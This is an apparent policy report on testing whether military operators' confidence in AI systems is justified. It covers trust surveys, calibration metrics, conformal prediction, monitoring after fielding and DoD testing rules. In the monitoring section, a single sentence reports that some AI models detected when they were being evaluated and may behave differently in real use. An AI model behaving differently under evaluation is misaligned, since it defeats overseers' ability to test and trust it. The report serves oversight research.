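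These results concern intentions, though, and the questions overlap. People rated "I can trust the AI assistant" and then rated statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation", about an assistant they had only read about, so agreement between the two is not very surprising. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* itself calls for tests against actual behavior. Even people's reports of their own conduct can differ greatly from what they did. In the 2026 experiment on varied explanations, reported reliance accounted for less than a fifth of the differences in how often people followed the advice.

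Stated trust and behavior can also differ for good reasons. Porter and Fealing note that people may use a system because they are bored or because the task is too hard to do alone. Razin and Alexander write that too much information can overload operators and force them to rely on a system they do not trust. They also cite experiments suggesting that people under stress will follow a robot into deadly danger even when they neither trust it nor think it competent. A commander therefore cannot assume that operators who report low trust in a system will not over-rely on it.

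### Sensors in the cockpit

A questionnaire captures only what people are aware of, and a fighter pilot cannot fill one in during a dogfight. In Air Combat Evolution, a program begun in 2019, the department's research agency, DARPA, looked for other signs of trust. DARPA wanted AI to handle the maneuvers of close combat while the pilot managed the wider battle, which requires the pilot to be willing to leave the flying to the AI.

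The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory fitted an L-29 training jet with sensors that recorded a pilot's physiological responses. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's commands, so the pilot in the back felt as if the AI were flying. DARPA said in 2021 that the researchers also wanted to compare how much the pilot looked outside to check on the AI with how much time they spent on the battle-management task. A pilot who trusted the AI would presumably check on it less.

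Physiological signals are difficult to interpret as trust. A pilot's heart may beat faster because of distrust, but hard turns, excitement and a heavy workload can have the same effect. To separate these causes, researchers could repeat a maneuver, having the pilot believe once that a human was in control and once that the AI was. Glances outside are easier to interpret, but they measure attention, and a pilot may look out of habit. Researchers would also need to know how well the AI was flying at the time, because a pilot who stops checking on it may be making good use of a reliable system or missing the start of an accident.

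DARPA has published more about how the AI flies than about how much pilots trust it. In April 2024, DARPA and the Air Force announced that AI had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The announcement gave the number of test flights and software changes, but no figure for pilots' trust. A month earlier, Razin and Alexander had written that measuring trust from physiology was still an active area of research. They recommended combining surveys with behavioral and physiological measures, to see whether people consciously trust a system and whether they act or react as if they do.

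### Why a high score is not justified confidence

A trust questionnaire measures only how much people trust a system, so a tester cannot judge from the score alone whether that level of trust suits the system's performance. Suppose two groups of analysts each use two labeling systems, one of which is right far more often than the other. The analysts fill in a trust questionnaire and predict how many of the next 100 labels will be right.

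| Group | System | Labels right out of 100 | Average trust score (1–7) | Right labels the group expects | Trust compared with performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | 90 | 5.5 | 89 | About right |
| First | Y | 60 | 5.5 | 87 | Much too high |
| Second | X | 90 | 3.5 | 64 | Much too low |
| Second | Y | 60 | 3.5 | 62 | About right |

The score of 5.5 accompanies well-placed trust in X but serious over-trust in Y. The score of 3.5 is appropriate for Y but would lead analysts to neglect X. An official who wanted high scores would praise the first group, even though neither group has noticed that X is much better than Y. Readers can see this problem only because the table includes the test results and the analysts' predictions.

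Testers can still learn something about calibration from a questionnaire if they change the system's performance and watch the scores. If software becomes much less accurate at night and operators' scores stay the same, the operators probably have not noticed. Testers only have to check that scores and accuracy move in the same direction, without working out whether a score of 5.5 corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. However, this method cannot show whether the scores fell far enough to match the drop in accuracy.

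People may trust a system the right amount without having good reasons. Liebherr and colleagues describe an immediate trust that people form when they first meet a system, based partly on what they already know and who vouches for it. In the factory experiment, 43% of participants kept to a steady pattern of reliance throughout the first round, so most of what they saw Helper do seems to have made little difference to them. Some may have had good reasons, because half of the participants had read an explanation of how Helper worked. But people can give the same answers to all nine TOAST statements whether their reasons are good or bad, so an evaluator would have to ask for the reasons and compare them with the evidence.

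### Whether the 2022 statement was right

The glossary's statement was too strong, and some of the evidence against it came from the department's own contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses. The institute ran its factory experiment for DOT&E, the department's operational test office, and had been publishing on TOAST for about two years before the Pathway came out. NIST, which the department had consulted for its definitions of trustworthiness, now credits validated questionnaires with advancing research on trust in automation.

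The word "no" is not justified even if the drafters meant only trust in AI. Researchers had designed these questionnaires for automation in general, and the large validation of the twelve-item scale on AI did not come until 2025, so in 2022 the drafters could fairly have treated AI as a separate case. But a method can exist before anyone has validated it for every use, and TOAST's statements apply to an AI system unchanged.

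The statement is much better supported as a claim about validated measures for operational tests. The studies of the twelve-item scale used students and people reading descriptions online. The TOAST research included a military-affiliated sample, but its comparison of scores with actual choices used online volunteers and an imaginary factory. None of these studies followed trained operators using a fielded AI system and checked whether their scores predicted when they would rely on it too much or too little.

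Such a study would be feasible. Testers could give operators TOAST or the three-item scale during an exercise in which the testers already know the correct labels and the software does well under some conditions and badly under others. They could then compare the scores with how often each operator accepted right labels and rejected wrong ones. The main difficulty would be finding enough operators, because reliably detecting a correlation of 0.3 between trust scores and behavior would take about 85 people, and many military tests have only a few dozen.

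## Machine confidence scores, monitoring and user feedback

The testing framework in the Warfighter Trust tenet consists of the confidence scores that a model attaches to its outputs, real-time monitoring of the system in use, and feedback from users. All three can help operators decide when to rely on a system, but only if someone regularly checks which outputs were right.

### Calibrating a model's scores

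A vehicle detector might attach a confidence score of 0.9 to a box it has drawn around a truck. The detector is calibrated if boxes scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time, boxes scored 0.7 are right 70% of the time, and so on. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why deep-learning models are often poorly calibrated. The last layer produces a raw number for each possible label, and a formula rescales these numbers to between 0 and 1. The results look like probabilities, but nothing in the rescaling makes them match how often the model is right.

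Testers usually measure the mismatch by the expected calibration error. They group outputs by score, find the gap between the average score and the accuracy in each group, and weight each gap by the group's share of all outputs:

expected calibration error = the sum, over the groups, of share of outputs × |average score − accuracy|

For 1,000 detections, the calculation might look like this:

| Score | Detections | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
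|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 65% | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 69.5% | | 0.065 |

The scores are always too high, by an average of 6.5 percentage points. An analyst who trusted the 0.9 scores would expect 50 errors among those 500 boxes, but there are 100.

A low calibration error does not make scores useful. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its score has a calibration error of zero. If the detector gave every box a score of 0.695, the scores would not help an analyst choose which boxes to check. With the original scores, an analyst who has time to check 200 boxes can choose those with a score of 0.5 and find 100 errors, compared with about 61 in a random sample of 200.

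The result also depends on how testers group the scores. If 500 boxes score 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, and another 500 score 0.6 and are right 70% of the time, the error is 0.10. If testers put all 1,000 in one group, the two gaps cancel out and the error is zero. The Brier score avoids this problem because it needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The detector in the table gets 0.204, slightly better than the 0.212 it would get by giving every box 0.695.

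Developers can often correct a model's confidence scores with little effort by fitting an adjustment to labeled data held out from training. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) did this for a model that predicts rain in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* The model's calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.008, while its accuracy stayed at about 80%.

The correction works only for the mix of conditions in the data. Suppose that 400 of the 500 boxes with a score of 0.9 were in desert images, where 92% were right, and 100 were in snow images, where 32% were right. The correction would lower all 500 scores to 0.8, which matches the average but is too low for desert and far too high for snow. An analyst also can't use the scores to learn about vehicles the detector missed, because it scores only the boxes it draws.

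### How well language models state their uncertainty

A language model can write out its confidence as a percentage after its answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were impossible to work out, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Five models did worse than that, and the worst scored 0.367. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of the single human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question.

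Models have done much worse at predicting whether they will complete a long task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. Asking an agent to review its finished work did not solve the problem. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Telling the agents to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

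*Blind Spots* (2026) reports the same tendency for tasks that models carry out by typing commands into a computer. Every model overestimated its success, by 13 to 41 percentage points. On the harder of two task sets, the models predicted lower success, but their actual success fell by more than their predictions did.

Confidence scores that are inaccurate as probabilities can still be useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. An audit left 87 problems. The model's average forecast for these was 62%, but it solved nine (10%), and its calibration error was 0.513. Still, it solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more (24%), compared with five of the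 other 70 (7%). The design probably exaggerated the overconfidence, because a list of problems that a model expects to solve will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated.

On this evidence, an officer who sees "80% likely to succeed" beside an AI agent's plan should not read it as a probability. The score may still help the officer decide which of several plans to examine first. Better training may bring such scores closer to actual success rates. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that leading models largely fail to express their internal uncertainty faithfully, but that rewarding them during training for expressing it faithfully consistently helped.

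### Prediction sets

Software can also give an analyst a set of labels that probably includes the right one. At the National Academies' 2022 workshop on justified confidence, Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania presented one such method, conformal prediction. In his example, a grainy photograph of a small animal may not show whether it is a squirrel, a weasel or a muskrat, but it rules out a truck. A larger set means more uncertainty, and the labels in it show what the software cannot tell apart.

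Conformal prediction works as an addition to any existing model:

1. Developers choose a "nonconformity score", which is high when a label fits badly with the model's output. A simple choice is 1 minus the model's confidence score for that label.
2. They calculate it for the correct label of each image in a labeled set that they did not use for training.
3. They find a threshold that covers 95% of cases. With 99 images, this is the 95th smallest value, which might be 0.85.
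4. For a new image, the software keeps every label with a nonconformity score of 0.85 or less, and so a confidence score of at least 0.15.

If the model gives an image 0.55 for "truck", 0.30 for "launcher", 0.10 for "bus" and 0.05 for "tank", the analyst sees "truck or launcher". If it gives a clearer image 0.97 for "truck", the analyst sees only "truck".

Hullman and colleagues explain the 95% figure with a simple ranking argument. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, the nonconformity score of its correct label is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set includes the correct label. This is true even if the model is poor or badly calibrated, though a poor model will produce larger sets.

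Roth stressed that the guarantee is an average over all cases. If 4% of images show snow, the software could include the right label for 99% of the other images and none of the snow images, and still reach 95%. An analyst looking at a snowy road therefore cannot assume that the set for that image has a 95% chance of including the right label. Hullman and colleagues found that applied research sometimes mistakenly describes these sets as giving "personalized" or "individualized" uncertainty.

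Developers can calibrate separately for snow, but one image may combine snow, dusk and a damaged lens. Roth presented an algorithm that aims for 95% in each of several overlapping groups, though someone still has to define the groups in advance.

The guarantee also requires new data to resemble the old. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examined eight tasks in a supply-chain dataset from the COVID-19 pandemic. The sets were supposed to include the right answer 90% of the time. After the pandemic changed the data, the rate fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77 in another.

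The guarantee can fail even when the data stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) found that sets calibrated under one setting could include the right answer much less often when a setting changed, such as how precisely a computer stores the model's numbers. A unit that compressed a language model to run on a laptop might therefore lose the guarantee without noticing.

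Some newer methods adjust the threshold during use, and Roth's algorithm can tolerate unexpected changes in the data. But these methods learn from their recent misses, so they need the correct labels soon after each prediction.

Even a valid set leaves the operator to choose among its labels. An analyst who sees "truck or launcher" does not learn that the model's score for "truck" was almost twice its score for "launcher". Hullman and colleagues cite work showing that such sets are ideal for someone who wants to guard against the worst case, but this will not suit every task. Members of the workshop's planning committee differed on how much uncertainty to show. Aaron Luttman thought seeing it could help operators explain their actions, while Catherine Crawford thought some decision-makers might find it unhelpful or even unsettling.

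### The operator's confidence and the model's score

A model's confidence score describes one output, while an operator's confidence is a belief about the system. An operator's confidence can be well calibrated even if the software displays no scores, and an operator can misread a perfectly calibrated score.

Nizri and colleagues showed people a predicted chance of rain and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. People's decisions followed the predictions more closely when these were calibrated and then adjusted for people's tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. To convey an 80% chance, for example, the system might display 90%. Calibration alone did not have this effect. People reported about the same trust in the model whichever version they saw.

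The two goals therefore conflict, because the display that people followed most closely would fail a calibration test. It is also unclear whether testers should want such a display, since following a prediction more closely does not necessarily lead to a better decision. An operator who learned that "90%" meant 80% might reasonably stop believing the display.

People may also give scores little weight. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answering questions with an AI could switch to its answer, but the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they did. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

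With practice, people can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people each judge 50 times whether an AI was right, using only its confidence score, and told them immediately after each judgment whether the AI had been right. Among participants with an overconfident AI, accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. In another group, whose AI was more often right when its score was low, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% never really learned the pattern.

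The experiment was much easier than military work. The scores separated right from wrong answers so clearly that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of cases correctly, and participants got feedback within seconds, which image analysts rarely do. Learned corrections could also cause errors after a software update. If analysts have learned to read 0.9 as 0.8 and the vendor then fixes the scores, they will rely too little on the software until they notice the change.

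### Monitoring after fielding

The CDAO's test team wanted testing to continue after fielding because AI systems are too complex to test under all operating conditions, and because the systems, their surroundings and their uses keep changing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), adds that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use.

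Rao and colleagues held three workshops, reviewed 87 papers, and divided monitoring into six categories, including whether a system still works as intended and whether people can understand it. They found that validated methods and even common terms were at an early stage, with gaps in detecting changes in data, keeping logs across many machines, and recording how people and AI influence each other. Practice in the department is also uneven. Three of the ten components GAO surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

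Ideally, a monitor would show how often the software is right today. Since the correct answers usually aren't known until later, engineers often track what they can measure immediately. Ankur Taly of Google described two such methods at the 2022 workshop. One compares recent inputs with those from a reference period and might trigger an alarm when images become much brighter because of snow. The other compares outputs in the same way and might trigger an alarm when the share of images labeled "launcher" rises from 1% to 4%.

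An alarm of this kind does not show whether the software is getting worse. The software may be reporting a larger share of launchers because it is mistaking fuel trucks for them, or because the enemy has moved in more launchers. Taly noted that large changes in the inputs need not affect performance much. In Lee's study, standard detectors flagged all eight tasks, but the strength of the alarm was almost unrelated to how badly a task failed. Investigating every alarm would waste much of an office's effort, but staff who learned to ignore alarms would miss the worst failures.

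Monitors can also miss shifts in the relationship between features, which Taly said are hard to detect. For example, green trucks may once have appeared mainly in woodland and now appear mainly in desert, while the overall shares of green trucks and desert images stay the same. He preferred to monitor how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions, which gives more weight to changes that affect the model's output.

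Reviewers can measure accuracy directly by checking a random sample of outputs. If they check 100 labels a week and the software is 90% accurate, chance alone will typically move the weekly result by about three points in either direction. They would notice a fall to 80% quickly, but a fall to 87% could go unnoticed for weeks.

### Status, deactivation and reporting

Together, lines of effort 2.2.2 and 2.2.3 cover feedback to operators on the status of a system in service, ways for them to deactivate it, and reporting of changes in its performance.

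Status feedback can show an analyst that a camera has failed, a data link is down or an image is unlike those in the tests. It usually cannot show that a particular label is wrong, so an analyst who takes a green light to mean that the labels are right will rely too much on the software. A more useful display might also show the conditions the tests covered.

At the 2022 workshop, Karen Feigh of the Georgia Institute of Technology presented evidence that operators benefit from seeing what information an automated system uses. In her study, people who understood this information better performed better at the task. They also trusted the AI's abilities less and were better at telling when it was mistaken, although the AI was unchanged.

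A way to deactivate a system helps only if operators know when to use it and can manage without the system. An analyst with 500 images to process before morning may leave faulty software running because there is no other way to finish. Letting the analyst turn off only the labels for snow images would help. Testers can measure how well deactivation works by introducing a fault during an exercise and recording how long operators take to switch the system off. They should also record how often operators switch off a system that is working properly.

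Reports from operators are the hardest of the three to interpret, because operators can report only the errors they notice. Suppose two units each receive 100 wrong labels a month from the same software. Analysts in the first unit notice 70 and analysts in the second notice ten, and both groups report half of the errors they notice. The office that collects the reports receives 35 from the first unit and five from the second, and might conclude that the software works better for the second unit, when the analysts there are over-relying on it.

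Reports are still valuable for finding kinds of error that testers did not expect. At the workshop, Heather Frase of CSET argued that the department should store data from systems in service and share it across programs. She compared AI with radar, where testers can draw on 80 years of gradual changes, performance tests and operators' experience.

### What logs could show about reliance

Software can log operators' decisions as they work, so the department could study reliance during operations without surveys or special tests. A useful log entry would contain the image, the software version, the label and confidence score, what the analyst saw, whether the analyst accepted the label, and how long the decision took. Once reviewers add the correct labels, they can measure over-reliance and under-reliance.

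Logs can be informative even before anyone knows which detections were wrong. In the example of 1,000 detections, 200 boxes had a score of 0.5 and half of them were wrong. If analysts accepted 196 of these boxes, they must have accepted at least 96 wrong ones. This conclusion depends on the scores being as accurate in service as they were in testing, and their accuracy may have changed.

To judge whether analysts rely on the software too much or too little, reviewers need to know the correct answer in individual cases, and in war they often learn it for only some of them. If patrols visit sites where analysts accepted the label "launcher" but never sites where they rejected it, reviewers can detect over-reliance but not under-reliance. If the findings take six weeks to arrive, the vendor may already have replaced the version of the software they apply to. And if reviewers treat a second analyst's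 judgment as the correct answer, but that analyst saw the software's label before deciding what the image shows, the judgment may repeat the software's mistake. iason, a firm that summarised the NIST report, lists collecting reliable ground truth among the difficulties of monitoring.

Ordinary logs also lack the analyst's own first answer, which reviewers need to calculate the correction and resistance rates. The department could ask analysts to answer first on a small share of images, but this would slow them down.

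Much of the bias would disappear if independent analysts examined a random sample of the logged images, using better imagery where possible and without seeing the software's labels. But if the software is 90% accurate, a sample of 100 images a week would contain only about ten wrong labels. Reviewers would need around ten weeks to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, how often a whole unit accepts wrong labels, and much longer to estimate this for any one analyst.

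## What the testing requirements ask for

A program with a fixed budget and schedule may never measure how its operators use an AI system unless it is required to. The Pathway assigned several offices to prepare for such requirements, and the department has since published test frameworks, guidebooks and a binding manual. The manual requires testers of many AI systems to examine users' confidence, but it does not specify how much confidence is appropriate, and it does not cover generative AI.

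### Five tasks in the Pathway

Four of the testing tasks belong to the Warfighter Trust tenet. Line of effort 2.1.1 calls for a framework for TEVV (test and evaluation, verification and validation) that turns the department's ethical principles into "testable conjectures". Line of effort 2.1.2 adds a toolkit with a library of metrics, 2.1.4 adds templates and standards, and 2.1.5 adds a framework for testing how people and systems work together. Under the Requirements Validation tenet, line of effort 4.2 calls for testable requirements.

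The Pathway assigns these tasks to specific offices, each of which must deliver a product. The office responsible for task 2.1.1 can complete it by publishing a framework, even if no test team reads it. Test teams have to follow the framework only when someone writes its contents into a department instruction, a program's requirements or a contract.

A testable conjecture is a statement that a test could show to be false. "The system is governable" is too vague to test, but testers could check in an afternoon whether "a trained operator can switch the system off within ten seconds of an alarm in at least 95% of attempts." None of the five ethical principles mentions trust or confidence, so a framework could cover all five and still omit the operator's confidence. "Traceable" comes closest, because it requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology. A tester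 could turn that into the conjecture that operators know the conditions in which a system performs badly.

### The CDAO's frameworks and tools

In May 2024 the CDAO (2024) announced test frameworks for AI models, human-systems integration, systems integration and operational testing, and described them as "aimed at building trust" in the department's AI. This aim is slightly odd, because a test that finds serious faults should reduce trust.

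The framework for human-systems integration corresponds to line of effort 2.1.5. According to CDAO's briefing *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (February 2024), the framework is for evaluating how well an AI capability helps people observe and orient to their environment, make informed decisions and carry out their missions. A test team that follows it has to consider people as well as software, which is an improvement over measuring accuracy alone.

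But software can help people without giving them well-placed confidence in it. Suppose analysts label 80% of images correctly on their own, and software labels 95% correctly. Analysts who accept every label improve from 80% to 95%, but they catch none of the software's errors. If its accuracy later falls to 70%, accepting every label will make them less accurate than they were working alone.

The CDAO briefing was for working-level testers, many of whom had no background in machine learning. It proposed guides, code repositories and other tools that would get them to an "80-90% solution", and listed JATIC, the department's set of software tools for testing AI. It also proposed turning best practices into policy to strengthen testers' position in negotiations, presumably because a program manager who is short of time can ignore a guide more easily than a rule.

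### What the operational testing manual requires

In October 2023, *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023) presented the operational test office's plans for testing AI. The office's rule on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024), took effect on December 9, 2024. According to a briefing from CSIAC (2025), a defense information centre, the department's instructions and manuals cover what is required, and its guidebooks cover how to do it.

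The Department of Defense manual binds the heads of the department's components, who act through program managers and operational test agencies, the organisations that run field tests for the military services. Tests of an AI model by itself "may include" the checks the manual lists, but tests of the model inside a complete system "must include" an evaluation of how it interacts with the human-machine team. Each program's test strategy must also contain a plan for evaluating that team.

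The manual sets specific requirements for testing the machine. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the developers' data, and the developers must not see it. The test data must represent real operations and include unfamiliar conditions, so that a model cannot pass by doing well only on data like its training data. The test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision (the share of reported targets that are real) and recall (the share of real targets that the model reports).

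It is less specific about people. Test agencies must collect the data needed to judge whether a system is effective and suitable, including data on "human-machine integration." Three items under this heading concern operators' confidence.

| Subject of evaluation in the manual | A result testers could record | What a good result could miss |
|---|---|---|
| How well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside its expected performance range | Share of the system's next actions that users predict correctly | Users who expect an error but accept the output anyway |
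| The "existence of confidence" between user and system, including the user's ability to interpret its decisions | Average score on a trust questionnaire | Users who are confident in a bad system |
| Users' ability to recognise and react to unexpected behavior | Share of planted faults that users catch | Users who also reject much of the correct output |

The measures in the middle column are suggestions, because the manual leaves the choice to testers. Its wording on confidence is the weakest of the three. If confidence only has to exist, an analyst who believes everything the software produces meets the requirement more fully than one who doubts its output at night. The item on unexpected behavior is much closer to a test of reliance, since an operator who catches a fault has resisted wrong advice. However, it covers only over-reliance, because an operator who rejected every output would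 also catch every fault.

The Department of Defense manual also calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators", so testers cannot rely entirely on informal impressions. But a quantitative measure such as a pilot's heart rate would not show whether the pilot's confidence was justified. The manual's glossary defines accuracy, precision and recall, but not confidence or trust. Nine months before the manual came out, Razin and Alexander had recommended combining validated trust surveys with measures of behavior, and funding the instruments to collect them. Alexander worked for the office that issued the manual, so it is a little surprising that the manual omits these methods.

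The manual therefore requires testers to evaluate matters related to calibration, but it doesn't require them to measure calibration itself, and it sets no threshold for operators. A reasonable defense is that the manual applies to everything from image classifiers to missile defenses, and no single number would suit them all. It doesn't set an accuracy threshold for models either. Developers are to repeat training until a model reaches the performance defined in the program's requirements. On this view, a threshold for operators also belongs in each program's requirements, and a test agency can only check whether a system meets those requirements. If they don't cover operators' reliance, testers can describe it but have no standard to judge it by.

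The manual's exclusions are harder to defend now than in 2024. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, because test procedures for this type were considered the most mature. It expressly does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, and is to be updated when test procedures for them mature. Test plans must nevertheless account for "hallucinations", a problem best known from generative AI. An officer who uses a language model to summarise patrol reports probably needs well-placed confidence at least as much as an analyst who uses a vehicle detector, but the rule on confidence covers only the analyst.

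### The 2025 guidebooks

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) is for government teams that test systems while they are still being built. It lists "calibrated trust" among the areas where testing will be critical to avoid costly rework. This is better language about operators than the manual's, because testing for calibrated trust requires comparing operators' trust with the system's performance, while a survey alone could establish the existence of confidence. The guidebook also recommends actions on human-systems topics. Because it is guidance, it can suggest how to measure calibration but cannot require a program to do so.

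Testing at this stage finds problems while they are easier to fix. Helmer and colleagues point out that tests with people traditionally happen late in development, when changes are difficult. If analysts overlook a small warning in a prototype, developers can redesign the screen within weeks. When a test agency finds the same problem just before fielding, the program manager may prefer to cover it in the training course instead.

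The Department of Defense guidebook explains why testers cannot cover every case. Models can be unpredictable and opaque, small changes in input can change their output, and developers often change the system faster than testers can keep up. These problems make it harder to generalise from particular tests. The guidebook's first release, like the manual, leaves generative AI for later. A Department of Defense (2025) guidebook on autonomous systems followed in September and covers the department's directive on autonomy in weapons.

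The February guidebook also addresses the problem behind line of effort 4.2. It says testers should help make requirements testable in principle and check that they can build a workable test program around them. A requirement that each of 10,000 analysts resist 80% of wrong labels, for example, would be testable in principle, but no program could afford the test.

### Writing justified confidence as a performance parameter

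According to the Pathway's glossary, key performance parameters, the requirements a system most needs to meet, must be measurable and testable. Each has a threshold value, the lowest acceptable result, and an objective value, the result the department would like. Such a parameter is easy to write for labeling software, which might have to label at least 90% of vehicles correctly in daytime desert images, with an objective of 95%.

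A requirement for operators' justified confidence is harder to write, partly because the Pathway's goal refers to AI in general. Nobody can test confidence in AI in general, so the requirement writer has to choose a system, a task and a group of operators. A draft for analysts who use the labeling software might look like this:

| What the parameter has to establish | Measure | Threshold | Objective | What is missing |
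|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software merits confidence | Correct labels in daytime desert images | 90% | 95% | A commander's decision that 90% is enough |
| Analysts' confidence matches its performance | Gap between the correct labels they expect in the next 100 and the actual number | 10 | 5 | A reason to choose 10 over 5 or 20 |
| Their confidence rests on evidence | How far their expectation moves when the test results change | Half of the change | All of the change | A validated test |
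| They act on it appropriately | Correction and resistance rates | Depends on the mission | Depends on the mission | Data from trained analysts |

The measure of expected labels works if testers apply it separately to each condition, so that opposite errors by day and by night cannot cancel out. But the threshold of ten is arbitrary. To justify it, someone would have to find out how large analysts' gap can get before their decisions become noticeably worse.

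The most difficult part is getting evidence that analysts' confidence depends on the test results, because a quiz can show only that they know the results. Testers could get better evidence from a real software update. Suppose a new version is right 75% of the time at night instead of 60%, and analysts read the new test report before they try it. Analysts who had based their confidence on the old report should now expect about 15 more correct labels in every 100, while those who had simply got used to the software may not change their estimate. But an analyst may still repeat the new figure to please the tester and then work exactly as before.

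The thresholds for behavior need not be arbitrary, because testers can derive them from what the mission requires. Suppose the analyst and the software are both right at first on 75% of images, only the software is right on 15%, only the analyst is right on 8%, and neither is right on 2%. If analysts keep every answer on which the software agrees with them, and never find the right answer when both were wrong, then:

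final accuracy = 75% + 15% × correction rate + 8% × resistance rate

The correction rate is how often analysts switch from a wrong answer to the software's right one, and the resistance rate is how often they keep their own right answer when the software is wrong. If a commander needs 95% final accuracy, analysts with a correction rate of 95% need a resistance rate of at least 72%. The minimum resistance rate rises to 81% if the correction rate is 90%, and to 100% if it is 80%. Analysts with a correction rate below 80% cannot reach 95% accuracy. The requirement should therefore cover the two rates together.

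If the commander needs only 90%, analysts can reach it by accepting every label, even though their resistance rate is then zero. The mission may be safe with such analysts as long as the software keeps its accuracy, but few people would call the analysts' confidence justified if they have no idea when the software fails. A program that sets requirements only for final results could therefore meet them without meeting the Pathway's goal.

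Most of a parameter for one system can be filled in if a commander chooses the required accuracy and researchers supply better grounds for the other numbers. "Justified" is harder to specify this way than "confidence". Testers can measure what analysts expect, but they still need a decision about how much evidence is enough to support that expectation, and that amount will differ between traffic counts and artillery targets.

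### What a test with 30 people can show

Even a well-written parameter may be impractical to test. Helmer and colleagues warn that most systems can get tens of test participants at best. How much this limit matters depends on the claim.

A requirement might be that at least 90% of analysts have a resistance rate of 80% or more. If 29 randomly chosen analysts all meet that standard, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the requirement is met, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. If one analyst fails, testers need a sample of 46. A test with a few dozen people can therefore support a useful claim about a much larger workforce, if testers can tell which analysts meet the standard.

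That takes many cases per person. Suppose each analyst sees ten images on which the analyst is right at first and the software is wrong, and passes by keeping the right answer on at least eight. An analyst whose true resistance rate is only 60% will pass 17% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% will fail 7% of the time. If all 29 analysts have to pass and each has a true rate of 90%, the chance that nobody fails is about 12%, so the test would usually reject an excellent unit.

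With 40 such images per analyst and a pass mark of 32, that chance rises to 64%, and an analyst with a true rate of 60% almost never passes. But in the example only 8% of images are of this kind, so each analyst would have to examine about 500 images in total, and the whole group 14,500. Planting extra errors would shorten the test but make the software look less reliable than it is.

Estimating an average takes much less testing. With ten useful images each, 29 analysts make 290 decisions, enough to estimate the group's resistance rate with a margin of error of about five percentage points, or somewhat wider because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. A program manager could use this to tell whether a new display helps analysts in general, but the group could average 80% even if five analysts accept every wrong label.

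Simulation can help if real people take part. The manual encourages testers to combine live exercises with "virtual" ones, in which people operate simulated equipment, and "constructive" ones, in which the people are simulated too. Razin and Alexander think that even a simulation with a very basic physical environment may be good enough to evaluate how people and AI work together. So analysts could work through several hundred images at a desk without any aircraft flying.

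The Department of Defense manual requires testers to validate and accredit the simulations they use to complement live data. Helmer and colleagues write that nobody can yet model human users in a validated way. Until that changes, a test agency that replaced human analysts with simulated ones would have trouble meeting this requirement.

Time also limits testing. Razin and Alexander argue that testers cannot fully test an AI system without its operators, or before those operators have had enough time to become familiar with it. Analysts may check every label on their first day because the software is new, and be much less careful after a month without a serious error. A one-day test would then overestimate how well they catch wrong labels in service. Helmer and colleagues add that testers have to repeat the test when the setting changes, possibly at short notice and in the theatre of war,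 where a unit will be reluctant to spare 29 analysts.

Attitudes to testing may also be an obstacle. When organisers of the Seoul session asked the audience what human-centred testing of military AI involves, more than half agreed that it includes testing systems with human operators, but more people disagreed than agreed that it includes measuring human performance with AI-enabled systems. An exercise in which operators are present but nobody scores their decisions would fit the description that most of the audience accepted. The poll is weak evidence of what testers think, because the question was loosely worded and only about a fifth of the audience worked mainly in testing. But many of the others worked on policy, law or diplomacy, and people in those fields help decide what testers have to do.

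### A smaller test office

Five months after the manual took effect, Hegseth ordered the staff cuts at the office that issued it, citing an internal review that found redundant and non-statutory functions.

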